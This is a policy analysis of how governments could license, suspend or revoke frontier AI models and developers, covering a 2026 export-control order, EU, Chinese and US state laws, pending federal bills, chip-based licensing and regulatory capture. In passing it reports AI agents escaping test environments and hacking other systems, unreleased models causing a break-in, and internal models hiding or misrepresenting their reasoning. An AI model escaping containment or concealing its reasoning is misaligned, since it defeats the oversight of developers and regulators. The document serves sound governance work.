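The June order shows that a government can take a leading model offline within hours if the developer is based in that country and complies. The threat of penalties was enough, so Commerce did not have to shut down any servers itself.

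But the suspension caused much less disruption than closing a frontier developer would. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and competitors sold similar ones. Most customers went back to the tools they had used the week before. In terms of the earlier model, the users' loss (U) was small and the share of it that substitutes could make up (s) was high. Anthropic also kept its right to train new models, which a developer license would have put at risk.

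Even so, the government kept the two models cut off for only eighteen days, whereas aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months. Rozenshtein noted at the outset that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that risk gave officials a reason to settle quickly. They might have kept the ban in place longer over a flaw that had already caused serious harm.

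The order also gave developers poor guidance on what to do. Anthropic argued that every model on the market can be jailbroken in some narrow way, so Commerce could have pulled any of them by the same standard. Spending more on safeguards would not reliably protect a company from such an order, though good relations with officials might, as they did for the East India Company under the Stuarts. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he warned that Commerce could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

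## Which powers to block or license frontier AI exist, and which are proposed?

In early December 2026, a company could release a frontier model in the European Union or the United States without a license. The EU can have a model taken off its market, China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public, and three American states require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In the US Congress, one bill would require approval for each advanced model, and others would let the commerce secretary halt a model. None of the main bills would create a developer license that the government could revoke.

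| Law or bill | Who or what needs permission | Who can stop a model | Ground for stopping it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody | European Commission | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | AI services for the public | Internet regulators | Unlawful content or another serious breach | In force since August 2023 |
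| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nobody | No official | None | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Auditors | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, or danger | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Models, which must meet federal standards | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |
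| Anthropic's draft | Nobody, though auditors register | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Leaked in October 2026 |

### Withdrawing a model in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft, but it doesn't need permission to put the model on sale.

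Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a released model and then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The act requires only that such a request be "necessary and appropriate". It sets a stricter test for a milder step, since the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

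A developer that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The act mostly leaves out what a developer does before release, because it exempts research, testing and development. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers those tests. If they are right, the Commission could not punish the companies for those tests, although it could recall a product that had harmed nobody.

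### Registration in China

Of the rules already in force, China's come closest to a revocable license. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

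Chinese authorities had registered 346 services by March 2025, so a state can check many models before release. But these checks mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public. A list of questions can reveal whether a model repeats banned slogans much more easily than whether it could escape its developer's control. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

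### Disclosure laws in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the act has no procedure for taking a model off the market.

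New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the general preference for transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

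State law still influences the federal debate. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act largely followed the states' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to matter elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One clause resembles a developer license because it forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file.

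The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers to provide a statement with little beyond the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. No official can refuse or revoke it. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The clause covers only developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a full year's penalty is about 1 percent of even the smallest covered developer's average annual AI spending.

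The bill would instead create a revocable license for auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if the auditor misled the department, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. It would also have to revoke the license if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

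The bill would require only "very large" developers to hire a licensed auditor. These are companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt. It would not have to file a disclosure statement either, because that requirement also has a revenue threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

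### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, including one it uses only internally, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

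1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
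3. To keep the model offline, the secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

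Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims, so a shutdown as short as Anthropic's in June 2026 could still end before a judge considered it. But the company would learn the reasons for the order and how to get it lifted, neither of which was in Commerce's June letter to Anthropic.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because the clause covers only actions that officials justify by citing such a risk. They could cite a smaller danger and use export controls, as they did with Anthropic.

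An emergency order applies to named models and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, to any modified versions of them and any later models trained substantially on their outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so a single order could delay much of a company's future work. The secretary could also renew the order indefinitely, which would be close to revocation for a named model, though the company would keep its other models.

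The bill is weaker when a danger is serious but not yet imminent. A large developer would owe up to $1 million a day if it broke its own published safety plan, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the plan. But the bill sets no specific penalty for ignoring an auditor's recommendations, as long as the developer reports accurately and on time how it intends to respond. On Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the bill has fines at the bottom and an emergency shutdown near the top, but little in between for acting on an auditor's warning.

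### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for a government power to block models, mandatory outside testing, and civil penalties tied to a company's revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Such penalties would rise as a company grows, unlike the fixed sums in the FRONTIER Act.

Four months later, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to meet nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act.

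The main difference is who decides whether to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, that this made a dangerous model much harder to block and that the draft set no standards for auditors, who would certify themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic called its clause overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

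The criticism of the court requirement is strong but not decisive. American judges can grant temporary orders within hours when the danger is clear, so the delay might be short in the worst cases. The requirement matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because a judge who has to be persuaded in advance will probably let through some models that the secretary would have stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same judge could overturn the secretary's decision only if it was unreasonable. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved. But much of the evidence about an AI model is technical and uncertain, so a standard that protects companies from arbitrary officials would also keep officials from acting on well-founded suspicions.

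### Approval under MONITOR, standards under SAFE

The other two main proposals would set conditions before a model reaches the public. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). In September he had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

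*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Developers could not release such a model without approval, and independent verification organizations would assess the models. This makes MONITOR the clearest case of model approval among the current bills.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model goes on sale unless the secretary intervenes, while MONITOR keeps it off the market until the regulator approves it. Inaction therefore blocks a release under MONITOR, much as the East India Company's privileges lapsed unless Parliament renewed them. But the regulator has less leverage once a model is released.

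Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, likewise says the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

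Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy are drafting the SAFE AI Act. Under their November outline, the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Under the later discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which is an easier test to meet than imminent catastrophe. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions.

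SAFE would cover more than individual models. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how many resources go into developing them. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The original FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for auditors, and developers would have a year to hire an auditor after the department licensed the first one with room for clients.

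### Where the bills stand

None of these federal proposals had become law by December 4, 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and get a committee vote on it in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

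Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking. The biggest change is that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would MONITOR and SAFE. The original aimed to override state laws including the California, New York and Illinois acts, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the original for setting uniform rules.

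This is a sharp reversal from the period that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, when the federal government opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

Other proposals would give the power to block a model to different departments:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take emergency action.
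- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who outlined a licensing plan in 2023, returned in 2025 with a bill for mandatory testing at the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).
- Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

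Schiff introduced MONITOR a month before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Every bill not passed by then will lapse, so MONITOR is probably best understood as a proposal for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

### Should the government approve models or regulate companies?

Supporters of model approval often cite the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The paper defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments plus a government license that depends at least partly on the results, and it identifies four ways in which a simple version of such regulation fits frontier AI badly.

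- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed compound at a stated dose. A developer can retrain a model after approval, connect it to new tools or let thousands of copies work together, and officials would have to decide which changes make it a new product.
- **Nobody knows the odds.** A drug trial can estimate how many patients will suffer a known side effect. For some AI harms, experts can't list all the possible outcomes, much less their probabilities.
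- **Harm can spread.** Most drug risks fall on the person who takes the drug, whereas a model that helps with a cyberattack harms people who never used it. A trial that watches only the users would miss this.
- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service. An approval that binds only the first may miss what the others do.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They thought better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

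Testing remained a weakness in 2026. In a June review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. ARI proposes that the government do the checking at first, then hand it over to approved private bodies as a market develops. Without good tests, a regulator that approves models will tend either to reject safe ones or to officially endorse dangerous ones.

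Dean Ball, who later criticized the June 2026 order, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, their 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying rules to developers based on characteristics such as how much they spend on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that training computation is becoming a poor guide to a model's abilities, partly because developers can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers. Some of the gravest risks also come from how a company behaves, including how it protects its weights and uses its models internally, and testing a single product would not reveal them.

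This argument is persuasive about what the rules should cover. Banking regulators, for example, examine a bank's management and controls as well as its individual loans. The main drawback of the spending threshold is that a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one distilled cheaply from a larger developer's, could fall below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan did not argue that every regulated company should need a license. Such a requirement would create the developer license that Graham and Altman discussed in 2023, which would also be the hardest permission for a state to withdraw.

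The original FRONTIER Act combines these approaches. It imposes duties on companies based on their revenue and spending, but its emergency orders apply to particular models. Such orders work reasonably well against a single dangerous model but less well when the problem is the company itself. For example, if a developer repeatedly failed to protect its weights, the secretary could stop all its models only by showing that each one presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

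## Could a revocation be enforced against an AI developer?

If Congress created a developer license and an American company lost it, officials could probably cut off the company's customers within hours, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. They would find it much harder to stop the company from using its models internally, training new ones or sending a copy of the weights abroad, because all of this can happen out of sight.

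| Activity | Who could stop it | How officials would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | The company, its cloud provider, payment firms | Anyone can try to use the service |
| Using models internally | The company, or whoever runs its data centers | Inspectors, computing records, staff who report it |
| Training new models | The company, its cloud provider and, slowly, chip suppliers | Long jobs on many connected chips |
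| Transferring the weights | The company's own security staff | Perhaps only when a copy turns up elsewhere |

### Internal use, training and copying

A revocation that banned only public release would leave the company with its best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies that developed them, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

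A revocation order would therefore have to cover internal use explicitly. It might still let staff run a model for safety tests, but then inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same servers.

Training a new frontier model is harder to hide than improving an existing one. It can take more than 100,000 advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and a cloud company would notice if a customer used that many. Improving an existing model can take far fewer, so a company could disguise some of that work as ordinary use.

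Copying a model's weights is the hardest thing to prevent. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another country in under half an hour.

Fair procedure can make a revocation harder to enforce, because a company that gets notice of a hearing also gets time to copy its weights. The regulators who closed the bank BCCI in 1991 avoided a similar problem by shutting its offices in several countries at once. An AI regulator could suspend the license first, send inspectors to secure the weights, and hold the hearing promptly afterward.

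### Data centers, chips, payments and managers

Data centers are the best place to enforce an order quickly. If the developer rents its computing power, the government can order the cloud provider to cut it off, and the provider has a reason to comply because it has its own business to protect. If the developer owns its data centers, officials would have to send inspectors or have the electricity turned off. Either way, officials would have few buildings to watch. According to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023.

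Chip supply is a slower means of control. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the main steps of production. They include Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking machines. Refusing to sell a developer more chips would limit its growth, but the developer would keep the chips it already had.

The US government might be able to ration chips under current law. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the Defense Production Act purports to let the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In theory, he could reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing conditions. The memorandum calls this a more aggressive use of the act than any before it, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress renews the act only for limited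 periods, so it would be an unreliable basis for a permanent licensing system.

Banks and card networks could stop a developer from collecting money. Congress used this method against online gambling in 2006. Some large foreign sites left the American market, but others found new ways to take payments. Blocking payments would hurt an AI developer's subscription business but would not stop the company from using a model for its own research.

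Personal penalties matter more after a revocation than before it. Fines deter a company that expects to keep earning money, but a developer that has lost its license may have little left for the state to take. Its managers can still lose their careers and their freedom. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would punish willful violations of an emergency order with up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show who knew about the violation, which is easier if the license names an executive responsible for each duty, as British rules already require of banks.

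### How a chip could refuse to work without a license

Officials would need less cooperation from the developer if its chips enforced the license themselves. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method called offline licensing, in which a chip needs a digital license that runs out with use:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number and the licensing authority's public key, a code for checking the authority's signature. Both sit in memory that the owner can't change.
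2. The developer asks for a license. The authority writes one that names the chip, carries a serial number and states how much computing the chip may do. It signs the license with a private key that only the authority holds.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the serial number. These checks stop the developer from forging a license, using it on a second chip or using an old one again.
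4. A meter on the chip counts the work. It could count ticks of the chip's internal clock, which are fairly easy to track and roughly follow the amount of computation.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new license.

Withholding the next license therefore works like refusing to renew a very short-term license, except that it takes effect without a court order or a visit to the data center.

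The size of each allowance determines how fast this happens. Suppose a license covers 30 days of work at full speed. A developer cut off on the first day could carry on for up to a month. It could also run only a quarter of its chips at a time, which would make the allowances last four months. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but each chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't tamper with.

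*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more ambitious version called FlexHEG. A second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor can check what kind of work the chip is doing, so it could require a license for large training runs but not for small jobs.

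FlexHEG's designers explain that refusing to renew a license is the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely. The owner controls every cable that reaches the chip and can block a shutdown signal, but can't forge the signed license the chip needs to keep running.

To address the copying problem, the device could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved FlexHEG chips could run them, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. The authority could sign particular models as safe to run without a license. A developer that lost its license would then be unable to train new models, but its customers could keep using any approved model they already had.

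Some of the technology already exists. Personal computers check their startup software for a valid signature, and Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But nobody yet knows how to issue and verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well the meters would resist tampering by an owner with money and physical access. FlexHEG's designers thought in April 2025 that achieving very high security could take several years. Chips sold before then would mostly lack the mechanism, and any country that can make advanced chips could keep making unlicensed ones.

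An early version might still be good enough for domestic use. A company with offices and executives in the United States would probably tamper with its chips only if it expected not to get caught. A foreign government might not care who noticed, so chips meant to enforce an international agreement would need much stronger protection.

### What can a regulator see?

A company faces no penalty for a violation that nobody detects. In the earlier example, the state could deter the company by revoking its license for one in twenty detected violations. If the chance of detection fell from 40 percent to 5 percent, the state would have to revoke it for eight in twenty detected violations.

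The best recent evidence on what outsiders can learn comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. The team saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of internal models, and interviewed staff. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the speedup was probably mostly due to AI doing part of the research.

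Someone who studied only Anthropic's public models could have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models were consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fit the data once METR added the internal models.

The company's own reports were not enough either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. If a license had made that threshold a condition, a regulator who relied on Anthropic's report might not have known to investigate.

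Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to have a second reviewer examine it.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report in late November, and the company refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic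 from showing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne is right that disclosure and publication are separate. Bank examiners routinely read confidential records without publishing them. A licensing authority could require the same access as a condition of the license and suspend any developer that refused. The committee cannot do this because it does not issue licenses.

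The US government can also demand some information from developers without licensing them. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," and the Biden administration used the act to require reports on the training, security and testing of powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, so neither developers nor regulators could count on the requirement lasting.

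METR's work also shows less about a developer whose license has been revoked than about a licensed one, because Anthropic invited METR in and could have ended the arrangement. A company that was secretly breaking an order would not invite METR in, so officials would depend on cloud records, surprise inspections and informants. Informants might be the most useful. Mills had more than two dozen sources for the debates over unreleased models, which suggests that a large company would struggle to keep a forbidden training run secret for long, though a small team could hide much more.

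Sometimes even the developer may not know about a breach. According to Mills, some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. A license condition that limits a model's capabilities is hard to enforce if the developer can't measure them.

### The case that licensing can't work

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known argument against enforcement when GPT-4 was the leading model. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that malicious actors can ignore a licensing law and train models anyway, so the state would have to monitor data centers for large training jobs.

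This objection is stronger against using licenses to stop all dangerous AI than against using them to discipline a known company. Terrorists don't apply for licenses, but a court can reach a frontier developer's employees, landlords and bank accounts. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening.

Their next premise is that training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they quote ($1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour). Their estimate is near the low end of that range, but bulk buyers usually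 pay less than the quoted prices.

The trend is real, but it applies to a fixed level of ability. O'Gara and colleagues note that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, so the frontier has remained expensive even as older abilities became cheap. A regulator could keep raising its threshold to cover only a few companies, but it would then lose control of each older generation of models, including any that were dangerous.

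Kapoor and Narayanan add that the know-how is already widespread, because several groups have published their code and training methods. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the details could speed up its competitors, which makes sense only if those competitors don't already have them.

They conclude that enforcement would require increasingly draconian surveillance and an unprecedented level of international cooperation. Governments would not need to monitor home computers as long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. But as a dangerous ability takes fewer chips to develop, a government that wanted to stop it from spreading would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The objection about international cooperation is harder to answer, because smugglers have already moved controlled chips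 across borders.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they say even that would gain a few years at most. If training costs fell as fast as in their image-recognition example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a little over four years.

The main disagreement is over whether a delay of a few years is worth having. A delay does little good if nobody uses it, because the same ability arrives anyway. It could be valuable if software companies used the time to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, or if researchers learned to control such models. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on licenses to contain AI permanently, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a regulator could stop a particular company this year.

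### Published weights

Revocation has almost no effect on a model whose weights are already public. The state can forbid the developer to train a successor, order websites to remove the files and tell cloud companies not to run them. Those steps would inconvenience casual users, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have them and could remove the model's safeguards with some further training. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run, so rules for cloud companies could limit mass use, but not use by people who own the hardware.

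In December 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. They were some months behind the best closed models on sale, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap between open-weight models and the unreleased models Mills describes must be larger, but outsiders have no good way to measure it.

A government that wants to control open-weight models has to act before publication, and American law makes that difficult. Export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains. A developer could also claim that publishing weights is free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think this claim would probably fail. They discuss a 1990s dispute over encryption software in which an appeals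 court declined to treat code as speech if it only instructs a machine. That ruling is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for releases.

A developer facing revocation might publish its model's weights to keep the model available or to make the order pointless. This is another reason to secure the weights before announcing the decision.

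### Moving abroad

The American trusts escaped revocation by getting new charters in New Jersey without moving their factories. An AI developer would have a harder time. It could send its weights abroad in minutes, but it would also need a willing host country, enough electricity and tens of thousands of chips. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and it could ask the allied countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment to refuse sales too.

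The government could also forbid Americans to help a developer whose license has been revoked. Existing export rules require American citizens and companies to get a license before they support certain projects abroad, such as making some advanced chips in China, and "support" includes any service or job that they know may assist the project. Congress could apply a similar rule to a revoked developer, so that its American engineers could not move overseas with the weights and keep working for it. But many researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, and the rule would be harder to apply to them once they had left the country.

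A relocated company would also lose American customers if the state barred it from selling to them, as Texas did with Waters-Pierce. This threat is strong while the United States is a developer's largest market, but weaker if a foreign government is willing to fund the company.

Foreign rivals make revocation less effective even if the developer stays in the country and complies. In the earlier example, revoking a small company's license prevented harm worth 10 but caused the state a loss of 7. Suppose that harm would have built up evenly over two years, and that a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model after six months. Revocation then prevents only 2.5 of harm, less than the loss of 7, so the state is better off leaving the license in place. The calculation changes if the danger comes from the developer's carelessness, such as poor protection of its model weights, because a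 rival's model would not reproduce that danger.

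## How could a licensing power be captured by companies or abused by governments?

AI developers might win over the regulator that licenses them, which would then overlook their violations and keep their competitors out. A government might also use the power to revoke licenses against a developer it disliked, for reasons unrelated to safety. The East India Company's history includes both problems. When Stuart kings wanted money, they licensed its rivals, and in 1695 the House of Commons heard that the company had bribed its way back into favor.

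### Capture in theory and in practice

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants because its members have far more at stake than anyone else. A rule that adds $5 to an air ticket costs each passenger too little to fight over, but it could be worth millions of dollars to an airline. Stigler thought an influential industry would prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main US routes since its creation in 1938.

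Congress began dismantling those controls in 1978 even though most of the big airlines wanted to keep them, so capture need not last. Capture is also hard to measure, and Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) found much more theory than evidence. One of the clearer findings was that households paid less for electricity in states where voters, rather than politicians, chose the utility regulators. In 2013 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often just because an industry gained from a rule. They thought capture was usually partial, so a weakened rule could still do some good.

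Studies of officials who later take private-sector jobs have reached different conclusions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents, of lower quality, to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that most government securities lawyers who left for private law firms had pursued tougher cases than their colleagues, perhaps to show how good they were. A law firm wants lawyers who can win, while a patent applicant mainly wants its patent granted. An official who approves AI models would be more like the patent examiner, and nearly all of that official's likely employers at the frontier would be applicants.

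### Expertise, jobs and campaign money

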